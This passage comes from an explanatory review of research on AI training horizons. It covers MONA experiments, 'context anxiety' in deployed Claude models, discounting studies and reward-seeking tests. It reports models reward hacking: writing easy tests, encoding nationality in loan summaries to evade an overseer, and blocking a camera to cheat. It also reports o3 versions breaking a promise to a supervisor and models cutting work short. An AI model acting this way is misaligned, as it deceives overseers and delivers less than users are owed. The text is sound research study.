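2. An overseer, either a person or another model, predicts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. This prediction becomes a second reward, r_A, called approval. The overseer must not base it on what the action actually leads to.
3. Training reinforces the action according to r_I + r_A, as if the episode had ended there. Rewards for later actions do not count.

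MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. For example, an agent might choose between 1 unit now and 2 units in five steps. Taking the single unit earns 1 immediately, and waiting earns 0. If the overseer expects the 2 units to arrive and gives waiting an approval of 2, training favours waiting. If the overseer sees no point in waiting, training favours the single unit. An innocent-looking action might also prepare a cheat worth 100 units three steps later. Ordinary training with γ = 0.99 credits that action with about 97 units from the cheat, while MONA passes none of the later reward back to it.

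Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective gives the agent an incentive to influence its immediate situation, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, so MONA does not prevent one-step hacks.

### Three tests of MONA

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. This score had a tenth of the weight of the reward for passing the tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write tests that were correct but easy to pass. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on tests it had not written. With MONA, the reward for the code no longer reinforced writing easy tests. On average over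 ten training runs, Gemini earned less reward but wrote better code.

In another test, the same model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the correct answer matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality 100% of the time. The model received 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded 0.4, while its average penalty for mentioning nationality stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA received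 about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference.

The remaining test, Camera Dropbox, takes place in a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, for up to 50 steps. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, because the designers want only one box in the hole. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the released results for neural-network agents:

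| Training | Cheats | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues report that the agent learned to cheat in two of their three runs with ordinary training. They also varied the horizon using an exact planning method and found that cheating became more common as the horizon grew. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

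The ideal approval came from a policy that already behaved as intended, which a developer would not normally have. Heath replaced it with approval from classifiers trained on examples. The best agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it had barely learned the task, and the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety.

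The source of the approval can matter more than the training horizon. In one version of the loan test, a frozen model completed the task from the agent's summary, and approval depended on the result. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, even though training still reinforced each action separately.

### Incentives and values in MONA

These experiments show that MONA changes which actions training reinforces, but not that the trained model is indifferent to later results. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning would provide, and that a model could still pursue a multi-step hack for other reasons, such as a "character" it acquired in some other way.

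The MONA paper also shows that if approval for an action exactly equals the future reward an optimal agent would expect after it, the best policy under MONA also maximizes total reward. A network trained with no weight on later rewards and one trained with full weight on them could therefore learn to behave identically. The first might care about approval, about the later results that approval predicts, or about neither. If it waits five steps for the 2 units, its waiting isn't evidence that MONA failed to make it myopic or that it cares about the future.

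The planning version of Camera Dropbox has its horizon built in. The language models could have internalized a horizon, but their tests had the same two-step structure as their training. A more informative test would give a MONA-trained model a new task in which an early action that no overseer had approved could increase a later reward. If the model understood this and still ignored the opportunity, that would be some evidence that it was indifferent to the later reward.

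### A control for what carries over

At least four things could explain why the 5-step web agent stopped early: a habit of stopping, a false belief about how many steps it had, a lack of skill at long tasks, or indifference to later results. Such a false belief would resemble context anxiety, which the next section covers. The agent's observations, as Shen and colleagues describe them, don't include a count of the remaining steps, but the agent could have counted its own past actions.

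To tell these explanations apart, a tester could adapt the method of Zhou and colleagues and the three tests described earlier. The tester would train one agent with a limit of 5 steps and another with a limit of 20, using the same number of successful runs, and then give both the same long tasks under three separate conditions. In one, the agent sees a step counter that it has good reason to trust. In another, someone divides the task into pieces of at most five steps, while the agent keeps its full history so that each piece does not look like a new task. In the last, the agent makes a single choice between a small result now and a larger one at step 25, which will arrive even if the agent has stopped by then. The predictions for the 5-step agent are:

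| Explanation | Counter shows 25 steps left | Task divided into short pieces | Small result now or larger one at step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping habit | stops early | stops early | larger |
| False belief about the budget | continues | stops early | larger |
| Missing skill at long tasks | stops early | continues | larger |
| Indifference to later results | stops early | stops early | small |

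The 20-step agent is necessary because the untrained model also stops early, so only a difference between the two agents would show an effect of the training limit. None of these studies made this comparison. Dividing the task into pieces is probably the most useful condition to add, because an agent trained with a short limit almost always lacks practice at long tasks, and a tester who does not compensate for that could easily mistake inexperience for indifference.

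The single choice has to be a real action within a task. A language model has been trained on a lot of text in which sensible people wait for the larger reward, so it might recommend waiting when asked but still stop at step 5 when doing the task.

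## Reports of deployed models that stop work early

Some language models in commercial use also stop long tasks early. In one case, engineers removed the behaviour by changing the model's estimate of how much room it had left. This is more direct evidence about the cause than the training experiments in the previous section.

### The context window and the token counter

A language model can use only the text that fits in its context window. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to working memory. The instructions, the user's messages, the results of tool calls and the model's own replies all count towards the window's limit. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, has a window of 200,000 tokens, and the newest Claude models have a window of one million.

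When a reply reaches the limit, it stops, even if the agent has changed only half the files it needs to. An agent that is told how much room it has left can save notes or finish a smaller piece of work first. Sonnet 4.5 and a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, get this information automatically. Anthropic's software puts the size of the window in the model's instructions and adds an update after each tool call, such as 35,000 tokens used and 165,000 left. No other Claude model receives these messages.

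Context anxiety is a model's tendency to end or abandon work because it believes it is running out of room. The name describes behaviour and does not imply that the model feels anything. An agent should save its work or settle for a smaller result if the rest of the task needs more tokens than remain. But it has to estimate both numbers, so it may stop too soon because it underestimates the tokens left or overestimates the tokens needed. It may also be wrong about what happens at the limit. Some software summarises the conversation at that point and lets the agent carry on, in which case a shortage of room is no reason to stop.

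### Cognition's larger window

Cognition makes Devin, an agent that plans, writes and tests software. *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025) reports that switching to Sonnet 4.5 raised Devin's planning performance by 18% and its overall test scores by 12%. But Cognition had to rebuild Devin to accommodate some of the model's new behaviors.

*'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025), a Fortune article, describes Cognition's account of the rebuilding. As Sonnet 4.5 neared its context limit, it began to summarise its work and make decisions more quickly. Sometimes it cut corners or left tasks unfinished even though it had plenty of room. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

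To remedy this, Cognition turned on a test version of the model's million-token window but capped Devin's use at 200,000 tokens. According to Nolan, this convinced the model that it had plenty of room, and the shortcuts disappeared.

Suppose Devin has used 150,000 tokens and needs another 40,000. With the ordinary window it has 50,000 left, which is enough, but if the model estimates that it has only 30,000, it will cut the work short. With the larger window, the model should estimate that it has about 850,000 left, although Cognition's cap still leaves it only 50,000. The estimate is now less accurate, but that does no harm as long as Cognition's software steps in before the cap.

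The model's underestimates of its remaining room are odd if it was receiving exact counts. Cognition tested it before its release, when the messages may have been different, or the model may have guessed badly between updates. The change was an engineering fix, not a controlled experiment. Nolan gives no figures for how often the model stopped early before or after it, and the larger-window mode may have differed from the ordinary one in other ways.

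### Summaries and fresh starts

Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its own work. Its October 2025 guide, *Claude 4 best practices*, warned that Claude might try to wrap up as it approached its context limit. The guide advised developers whose software summarises the conversation automatically to tell the model so. The suggested message includes both an explanation that the model can continue indefinitely and an instruction never to stop a task early. If the message works, we can't tell whether it corrected a false belief or the model just followed the instruction.

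In a later engineering post about agents that build whole applications, Anthropic compared two ways to handle a full context window. In compaction, the software replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, and the same agent continues. In a context reset, the software clears the window and gives a fresh agent a description of the work so far and the next steps. Compaction alone did not get good results from Sonnet 4.5 on long tasks, so resets became essential, although they made each run slower and more complicated.

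The belief explanation could still be right even though compaction failed. A summary frees up room, which should relax the model, but Anthropic says that compaction does not give the agent a clean slate, so the anxiety can persist. Perhaps the summary reads like the record of a job that is nearly over. The model may also have written poor summaries, and a model that leaves out important details will do badly afterwards even if it isn't worried about space. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that on BrowseComp, a test in which agents search for information, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however large its compaction budget was.

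The success of resets is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Besides showing context anxiety, models often lose track of long tasks as the window fills, and Anthropic says that resets help with both problems. A reset also shortens the agent's history, so it would help an agent that simply dislikes long sessions. Cognition's remedy is more informative because it changed the apparent limit without shortening the history.

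The engineering post says that the later Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour, which let the engineer drop the resets and run each build as one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes slightly further and says that the behaviour was "gone" and the resets had become unnecessary.

Opus 4.5 may have learned to judge its limits better, or it may have lacked the cue. According to the current documentation, it does not receive the token counts that Sonnet 4.5 does. If that was already true when Anthropic compared the two models, they differed in their inputs as well as their training. Testing Opus 4.5 with the same token counts would have separated these explanations.

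### What newer models do

The behaviour has not disappeared entirely. *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's guide to a 2026 model with a million-token context window, says that in rare cases during very long sessions, the model may suggest starting a new session, offer to summarise and hand over, or trim its own work. This happens most often when the surrounding software shows the model a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide the countdown where possible, or otherwise to reassure the model that it has ample room. The same guide says that Fable 5 can complete runs lasting several days.

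A countdown is presumably accurate, so Fable 5's mistake in these cases is probably not about L. It may overestimate how much room the work needs, or wrongly expect the work to be lost at the limit. It may also have learned to start handing over whenever it sees a falling number, possibly without making any estimate.

Newer models also stop early for reasons that have little to do with context. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that on complex tasks the model sometimes announces its next step and ends its turn without taking it, or asks permission for something the user has already requested. It recommends a long set of instructions, including one not to stop because the session is long. But much of the effect comes from the opening, which tells the model that nobody is watching and that asking a question will hold up the work. This suggests that the model often stops because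 it expects a person to reply, as someone would in a conversation but not during an overnight run.

### Tower of Hanoi

The most systematic study, *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026), uses the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so the length of a full answer is known in advance. It rises from 3 moves for 2 disks to 4,095 for 12.

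Six models each received 30 puzzles at each of nine sizes and had to reason about the solution, then list every move. Technical errors made 35 of the 1,620 runs unusable, leaving 1,585. Another language model read the reasoning and looked for remarks that the answer would be too long to write out. The researchers attributed failures with such remarks to anxiety and other failures to a lack of capability.

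| Model | Puzzles solved | Failures attributed to anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 68% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 64% | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 66% | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 74% | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 5.1% |

These figures imply that Sonnet 3.7 failed with signs of anxiety in about 23% of all its attempts, and Sonnet 4.5 in about 3%. Yet Cognition and Anthropic found Sonnet 4.5 very anxious. The study may be measuring a different behavior, since declining to write out a very long list is not the same as hurrying at the end of a long coding session.

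Igbinedion and colleagues then compared runs while controlling for the model and the number of disks. Anxious runs were 15.3 percentage points less accurate, and when they succeeded, they used about 2,300 (54%) more tokens. These are correlations, and a model might be more likely to comment on a puzzle's length when it is struggling to solve it. On a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, anxious runs were again less accurate, but their correct answers were shorter than those of other runs.

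The detector is only moderately reliable. Three people labelled 50 samples of reasoning. The detector flagged 21% of the samples they considered free of anxiety and missed 20% of those they considered anxious. The people's labels did not match one another much better than they matched the detector's.

### Did the models misjudge the length?

Igbinedion and colleagues argue that the models give up because they overestimate how many tokens they need. After each run, the researchers showed the model its final answer and asked it to estimate the number of tokens. Models overestimated by about 24% in anxious runs and underestimated by 19% in the others.

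These estimates came after the model had given up or finished, so they don't show what it expected beforehand. Answer length could also produce this pattern. If models tend to overestimate short texts and underestimate long ones, runs with abbreviated answers will show overestimates, whatever made the model abbreviate.

An error of 24% is also too small to explain most of the early stopping. A full answer for 10 disks has 1,023 moves and takes Claude about 25,600 tokens. Adding 24% gives about 31,700, still less than half of the 64,000 tokens allowed. Such an error could matter at 12 disks for the other models, which use about 13 tokens per move. Their full answer takes about 53,000 tokens, and 24% more would exceed the 60,000-token limit for two of them.

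At 12 disks, however, the Claude models were correct that the full answer was too long. At about 25 tokens per move, it would take over 100,000 tokens, far more than the limit allowed. Judging by the accuracy at each size, about a third of Sonnet 3.7's failures were on 12-disk puzzles. It declined nearly all of the hardest puzzles, so almost half of the failures that the study attributes to its anxiety may have been correct judgements.

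On the smaller puzzles, the models may have greatly underestimated their limit, which the task instructions did not mention, or they may have thought that readers would not want a thousand lines of moves. The detector counted remarks that a full answer would be impractical as well as remarks about running out of room, so a learned preference for short replies, which would concern length rather than time, could explain some of these cases.

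### Training the anxiety away

Igbinedion and colleagues also tried to train the behaviour out of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. They collected correct solutions from several models, discarded any whose reasoning showed signs of anxiety, and trained the model to imitate the reasoning but not the lists of moves. They trained on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested on puzzles with odd numbers. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same amount of correct reasoning without filtering out signs of anxiety.

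| | 3 disks | 5 disks | 7 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety rate before training | 5% | 28% | 63% |
| Anxiety rate after training | 2% | 12% | 34% |
| Puzzles solved before training | 96.7% | 76.7% | 3.3% |
| Puzzles solved after training | 96.7% | 83.3% | 6.7% |
| Puzzles solved after training on all correct reasoning | 93.3% | 46.7% | 0.0% |

Training cut the anxiety rate by more than half at 3 and 5 disks and by 46% at 7. The comparison with the other copy, which learned from all the correct reasoning, is good evidence that removing the anxious examples mattered, especially at 5 disks. On small shortest-path grids, which were not part of the training, success rose from 3.3% to 30.0%. But it also rose to 23.3% in the other copy, so most of that gain came from imitating good solutions in general.

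On the 7-disk puzzles, the model complained about length far less after training and reasoned at much greater length, but it still failed over 90% of the time. Someone who read its anxious remarks before training might have mistaken a lack of ability for a lack of effort.

The training does not show what changed inside the model. Imitating calm reasoning could correct a false belief about length, replace a habit of giving up, or weaken a preference for short answers.

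### A belief, a preference or a limit

Of the tests described earlier for separating these explanations, engineers have come closest to carrying out the one that corrects the model's belief. Sonnet 4.5 stopped hurrying when Cognition gave it a million-token window but capped its use so that sessions stayed the same length. If the model had been giving less weight to later results, it would still have hurried, because the work would take just as long. The larger window would not have helped if the model were unable to manage a long session, since the sessions were no shorter. The result suggests that the model hurried because of a belief about how much room remained, and it counts against a terminal preference for finishing soon.

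A habit could produce the same result. If the model has learned to wrap up whenever fewer than 50,000 tokens remain, the larger window would keep the count above that threshold and never trigger the habit. To rule this out, a tester could leave the counter running and tell the model, truthfully and without ordering it to keep going, that the software will save the work and continue it in a new window. A model that acts on its beliefs should then continue, while one that reacts to the number should still stop. Anthropic's suggested messages are close to this, but they combine the information with instructions.

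Sonnet 4.5's note-taking is further evidence against indifference to what happens after its context window ends. Nolan reports that the model wrote notes and summaries for itself, more noticeably near the end of the window. An agent that cared about nothing past that point would have no reason to leave notes for whoever continued the work. But training may have rewarded note-taking directly, in which case the notes would be weak evidence about the model's values.

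None of these sources describes a guaranteed trade, such as a choice between a rough result now and a better one that a fresh session will certainly deliver. Given that choice, Sonnet 4.5 should pick the better result if its only problem was a belief about how much space it had left.

The reports also don't establish which part of training caused the behaviour. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, made the plausible guess that Anthropic had trained the model inside Claude Code, its coding tool, which also summarises long sessions. Training with the token counter might have taught the model to hurry as the number fell, particularly if runs that hit the limit earned no reward. Short training runs can also make an agent tend to stop early, as the web-agent experiments found, and a model might even have learned to do so from people's writing about deadlines.

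If a fixed window in training caused context anxiety, then a computational limit would have shaped the model's expectations without becoming something it values. Testing for that cause would require at least two copies of a model, one trained on runs that ended at the limit and one trained on runs that continued in a fresh window. If both were given the same long task with the same counter and only the first hurried, the cause would probably be the way training handled the limit.

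## Tests of what trained language models prefer and pursue

Economists measure people's patience by asking them to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Researchers now ask language models the same questions. These choices resemble the guaranteed trade described earlier, except that the money is hypothetical, so the model gives up nothing by choosing either option.

### Fitting a discount rate

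Most of these studies assume the hyperbolic discounting described earlier, so A dollars after D days are worth A/(1 + kD) dollars today. A higher discount rate, k, means less patience. Someone who is indifferent between S dollars today and L dollars in D days must have

k = (L/S − 1)/D.

Suppose an agent answers three questions:

- It takes $20 today over $22 in 50 days. The two are equal at k = 0.002, so its k is higher than that.
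- It waits for $30 in 50 days instead of taking $20 today. The two are equal at k = 0.01, so its k is lower than that.
- It waits for $70 in 50 days instead of taking $20 today. This only shows that its k is below 0.05.

Any k between 0.002 and 0.01 fits all three answers. A common scoring method takes the geometric mean of the two limits, which is about 0.0045. At that rate, $30 in 50 days is worth about $24.50 today. If the answers conflict, the method uses the k that fits the most answers.

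Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave several models a standard questionnaire with 27 such questions. They compared the results with those of people who took it in a 1999 study:

| | k (per day) | Answers that fit k |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Claude | 0.0016 | 93% |
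| Gemini | 0.0016 | 93% |
| People who did not use drugs | 0.013 | 96% |
| People dependent on heroin | 0.025 | 94% |

By this measure, the models are five to eight times as patient as the people who did not use drugs. But a finer test of the two Qwen3 models suggested that they are less patient than those people. For each question, the researchers fixed the immediate reward and the delay, then varied the later reward to see whether the model would change its answer. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 26 of the 27 questions, with a median k of 0.018. Qwen3-8B did so on only eight, with a median of 0.057. Both medians are above the human value of 0.013.

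Some individual answers make little sense under any discount rate. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it took $31 today over $620 in a week, which would require a k above 2.7. It also took $47 today over $924 in 160 days but waited for $925, even though its reasoning favoured the immediate money both times.

Results from other studies also differ. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a hyperbola closely fits GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other amounts up to five years later. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not become steadily more willing to wait as the extra payment grew or the delay shrank. These studies used different models, amounts and delays, so they don't strictly contradict one another, but their results are a good reason not to treat a fitted k as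 a fixed property of a model.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues told the Qwen3 models to answer the questionnaire as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances, so the fitted k may describe a model's prediction of that person's preferences rather than the model's own.

### Choices with a deadline

It is easier to tell whether a model is patient or confused when the question has a right answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Most of the prompts told the model to choose the option with the greatest benefit within a given period. When that period was one, two or five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time. Each model answered 960 prompts, 288 of which used one of these three periods.

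On those 288 prompts, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B that always answers without reasoning first, chose the ten-year option about half the time. It nearly always picked whichever option came first, and when the researchers swapped the order, it chose the same sum in at most 6% of pairs. A tester who always listed the $20,000 first would have concluded that the model takes deadlines into account, while one who always listed it last would have concluded that the model is unreasonably patient. The original Qwen3-4B did worse, choosing correctly only 24% of the time.

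Several larger commercial models did much better. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 were right every or almost every time, and o3 and GPT-5.4 Mini were right at least 95% of the time. The Claude models almost never take the larger sum when the deadline is under ten years and almost always take it at ten. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that these models follow a simple rule, but correct reasoning would produce the same switch, since the larger sum arrives at ten years. Moving the payment to year four or seven would show whether the switch moves with it.

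When the prompt gave no deadline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the later, larger sum 96% of the time, and the order of the options made little difference, so this default is fairly stable. The model also chose correctly when the deadline was six months. Its mistakes with deadlines of one to five years look more like a limit on ability than a preference for the distant future.

The answers without a deadline also conflict with the questionnaire. Waiting ten years for $100,000 instead of taking $20,000 in six months makes sense only if k is below about 0.0015 per day. The original Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025 on the questionnaire, which favours the $20,000, yet 97% of the time it chose the $100,000. Its choices are therefore inconsistent, and an earlier section explained that even consistent choices can't identify a preference on their own.

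### Looking inside the network

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, its activations, which later layers read and modify. Researchers use these activations in several ways:

- **Probing** trains a simple classifier to predict something from the activations at one layer, such as whether an answer is short-term or long-term. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model might not use it.
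- **Activation patching** runs the model on two different prompts and copies some of the activations from one run into the other. If the answer changes, those activations affect the choice.
- **Steering** adds a vector to the activations while the model is working. The vector is often the average activation for long-term answers minus the average for short-term ones, multiplied by a chosen strength.

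Rios-Sialer and colleagues applied all of these to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Their best probe, at layer 26 of 36, distinguished short-term from long-term answers with 99.2% accuracy.

One patching experiment used two prompts that differed by a single sentence, which set a time horizon of eight months. With the sentence, the model chose $20,000 in six months. Without it, the model chose $500,000 in ten years. The researchers then copied activations from the eight-month run into the other run, one layer at a time. Copying had little effect at layer 20, but by layer 24 it switched the choice almost completely. The positions that mattered were the words that stated the horizon and the place where the model begins its answer. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, appears to carry the horizon from those words to the start of the answer.

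Across four methods, the evidence pointed to layers 17 to 35, with an especially strong effect from attention in layer 24. This localization is rather broad, since the range covers the last 19 of the 36 layers (numbered from 0). A probe on many of the same layers could also predict how reliable a chain of reasoning was, so the region isn't specific to time.

Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, several layers before the one where the probe was most accurate. The researchers compared the average log-probability per token of a long-term and a short-term answer to each of 20 prompts. Without steering, the long-term answers scored 0.17 higher. Steering at layer 22 increased the difference to 1.39. The increase of 1.22 corresponds to a factor of e^1.22 ≈ 3.4 in the odds, but this is an average per token, so it doesn't mean that the model chose the long-term answer 3.4 times as often. Somewhat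 stronger steering made the model's writing incoherent.

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, steered a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and tested whether the effect carried over to a different kind of question. They built their vector from answers to questions about matters such as project plans, where one answer concerned the next 30 days and the other the next ten years. They then asked the model for advice on 768 offers of money now or later, with delays from one hour to ten years. From the answers, they estimated how many times larger the later sum had to be before the model was indifferent. For steering at layer 40, the averages were:

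| Steering | Later sum needed, as a multiple of the sum now | Advised waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly towards short-term | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| Strongly towards long-term | 1.12 | 80.4% |

Random vectors of the same size had smaller effects, with no consistent direction. The steering vector did not come from questions of this form, so this is good evidence that it affects something money choices and project plans have in common. That may not be time preference specifically, because long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent, as Mráz and Shenk point out. The strongest steering vector was also over a third as long as the activations it modified, so it probably changed other things as well.

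Steering also affected the model's ability to plan. On a travel-planning benchmark, moderate steering towards the long term made itineraries more sensible, but steering towards the short term or very strongly towards the long term made them worse. A model that waits more often after steering could therefore value later rewards more, expect them more confidently or reason about them better. The researchers would need to combine steering with tests of belief and foresight to tell which.

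### Training horizon or human text

If a language model discounts the future, it could have learned to do so from a shortcut in training or from its training text. A discount factor seems an unlikely source. The guide to agentic AI cited at the start gives γ = 1 as the setting for language models, which would leave no discount to internalize. This is general guidance that individual developers may not follow, but a lower γ would apply to each token or action rather than each day. The word "later" takes the same number of tokens whether the money arrives in a week or in ten years, so discounting tokens would not by itself favour "now". To discount the future as a result, the model would have to generalize from delays in its own output to delays in the world.

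A limit on episode length raises the same difficulty. No training episode lasts ten years, so a model can only have learned about ten-year delays in reward from descriptions of them.

Human text is a more natural explanation, and some evidence supports it. *Utility Engineering* reports that hyperbolic curves, which also describe people's choices, fit larger models better than smaller ones. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model justified its choice between amounts of a few cents by referring to the hyperbolic discounting that people often show. Neither result is conclusive, because poor foresight and uncertainty about risk can also produce a hyperbola, and a model's explanation of its choice may have little to do with how it chose.

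The effect of assigning the model a role is more informative. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to answer as a heroin user in treatment, its k on the questionnaire rose from 0.0025 to 0.0041, in the same direction as the difference between the two groups of people. But when Qwen3-8B reasoned in the same role before answering, it often wrote about recovery and self-control, and it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 questions. It even chose to wait 117 days for $54 instead of taking $54 at once, as practice in impulse control. People have written about both the impulsiveness of addiction and the patience of recovery, so a model that learned from their writing could reproduce either.

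Later training also matters. The two versions of Qwen3-4B are the same size, but the original became gradually more willing to wait as the deadline moved from six months to ten years, while the Instruct version's choices mostly depended on the order of the options over much of that range. Studies of risk preferences show that researchers can also use training to change a preference deliberately. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found that the training a model receives after its initial training on text can effectively adjust its attitude to risk. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a risk-aversion parameter of 0.0045, and the fitted value on choices outside the training set was 0.00456.

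So training can give a model a precise economic preference that holds for new choices of the same kind. But that training targeted the preference directly, while a developer who shortens episodes to save computation is not trying to instill one. None of these studies tested whether such a shortcut can produce an economic preference as a by-product. A test would compare models trained under different limits, like those proposed in earlier sections, by asking them questions about money.

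### Teaching a model what its grader wants

A capable model may also recognize a direct question as a test and give whatever answer it thinks the tester wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, saw this when they told models in the prompt about the preferences of a grader, the automated process that scores a model's output during training. One model treated the stated preference as a trap and did the opposite.

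The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained beliefs into the models instead. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a world in which the grader rewards one thing and another party wants the opposite. For instance, the grader might reward single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones.
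2. The researchers train one copy of the model they are testing on these documents. They train another copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
3. Both copies do the same task. If each copy tends to do what it believes the grader rewards, the model is reward-seeking by the paper's definition.

The documents describe what each party wants but never show a model acting on it, so the copies have no example to imitate. The opposing party is necessary because a model that learns only that graders like single quotation marks may infer that users like them too. In early experiments without an opposing party, this kind of inference made the results useless.

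Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which included no safety training. They taught the models about three features of coding style and tested them on 14 sets of tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Results changed comparatively little across versions when the conflict was between two of those three. This suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to the grader specifically, rather than to authority in general. The increase was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on some other tasks, including a set of more realistic programming exercises.

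They also tested a choice between honesty and finishing a task. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke its promise:

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

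The researchers compare rates of coding style by their log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), because raw rates near 0% or 100% can hide an effect. On that scale, the difference between the two beliefs is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents, so it may already have assumed that its grader rewards finishing the task.

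Some evidence supports the method. When Højmark and colleagues trained models to please either the grader or OpenAI's leadership, the method identified the right party on all four sets of tasks. It was less reliable for a model trained to please users. They also tested a version of GPT-OSS-120B that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python problems, the grader's supposed preference shifted how often this model used one coding feature by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, however, and training on millions of words of false documents might have side effects.

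This is better evidence that a model has taken up its training signal than most experiments so far provide, because the researchers tried to change only what the model believed about that signal, and its behaviour changed accordingly. It also counts against a strong reading of Turner's argument about reward. It does not establish internalization in the strict sense, because the model's interest in the grader's approval could be terminal or instrumental. Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both.

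For the same reason, the results don't establish the model's time horizon. A model that cares only about its score in this episode and a model with plans for the next decade could both break the promise. But the method could help to study time horizons. Suppose one copy learns that the grader counts only what a program does by the end of the task, while users care whether it still works in a year. The other copy learns the reverse. If the first copy writes code that soon breaks and the second writes code that lasts, the model's apparent short-sightedness depends on its belief about what the grader counts. If both write code that soon breaks, a preference or a lack of skill becomes a more likely explanation.

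### What a policy reveals about its horizon

A tester who sees an agent ignore a later consequence needs to know whether the agent could have foreseen it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that for some agents, the policy alone answers part of this question. They consider agents that can pursue many different goals on request, where a goal may consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence. A world model here means an estimate of the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another. If the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, an observer can recover P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

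√(2P(1−P)/((n−1)(1−δ))).

For P = 0.5 and an agent that always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 when n = 51 and at most 0.01 when n = 5,001. The observer gets this information by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and seeing which one it attempts. Similarly, if a skilled gambler bets on seven or more heads in ten tosses rather than six or fewer, an observer can infer that the coin lands heads more than about 65% of the time.

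The result is very different for a myopic agent, which Richens and colleagues define as one whose goals must all be met immediately after its next action. They prove that even an optimal myopic agent's policy puts no useful limit on P, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent only has to choose the action most likely to work. It will choose the same action whether two actions' chances of success are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1, so it never needs to represent those probabilities.

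This theorem concerns what an agent must know, not what it cares about, so it bears only indirectly on inferring an agent's horizon from its policy. An agent that performs perfectly on one-step tasks may neglect later results simply because it doesn't know what they will be. A myopic agent, meanwhile, doesn't need a world model but may have one anyway. A language model, for example, can learn a great deal about long-term consequences from text. Evidence that a network represents the future, such as an accurate probe for time horizon, therefore doesn't show that the network gives the future any weight.

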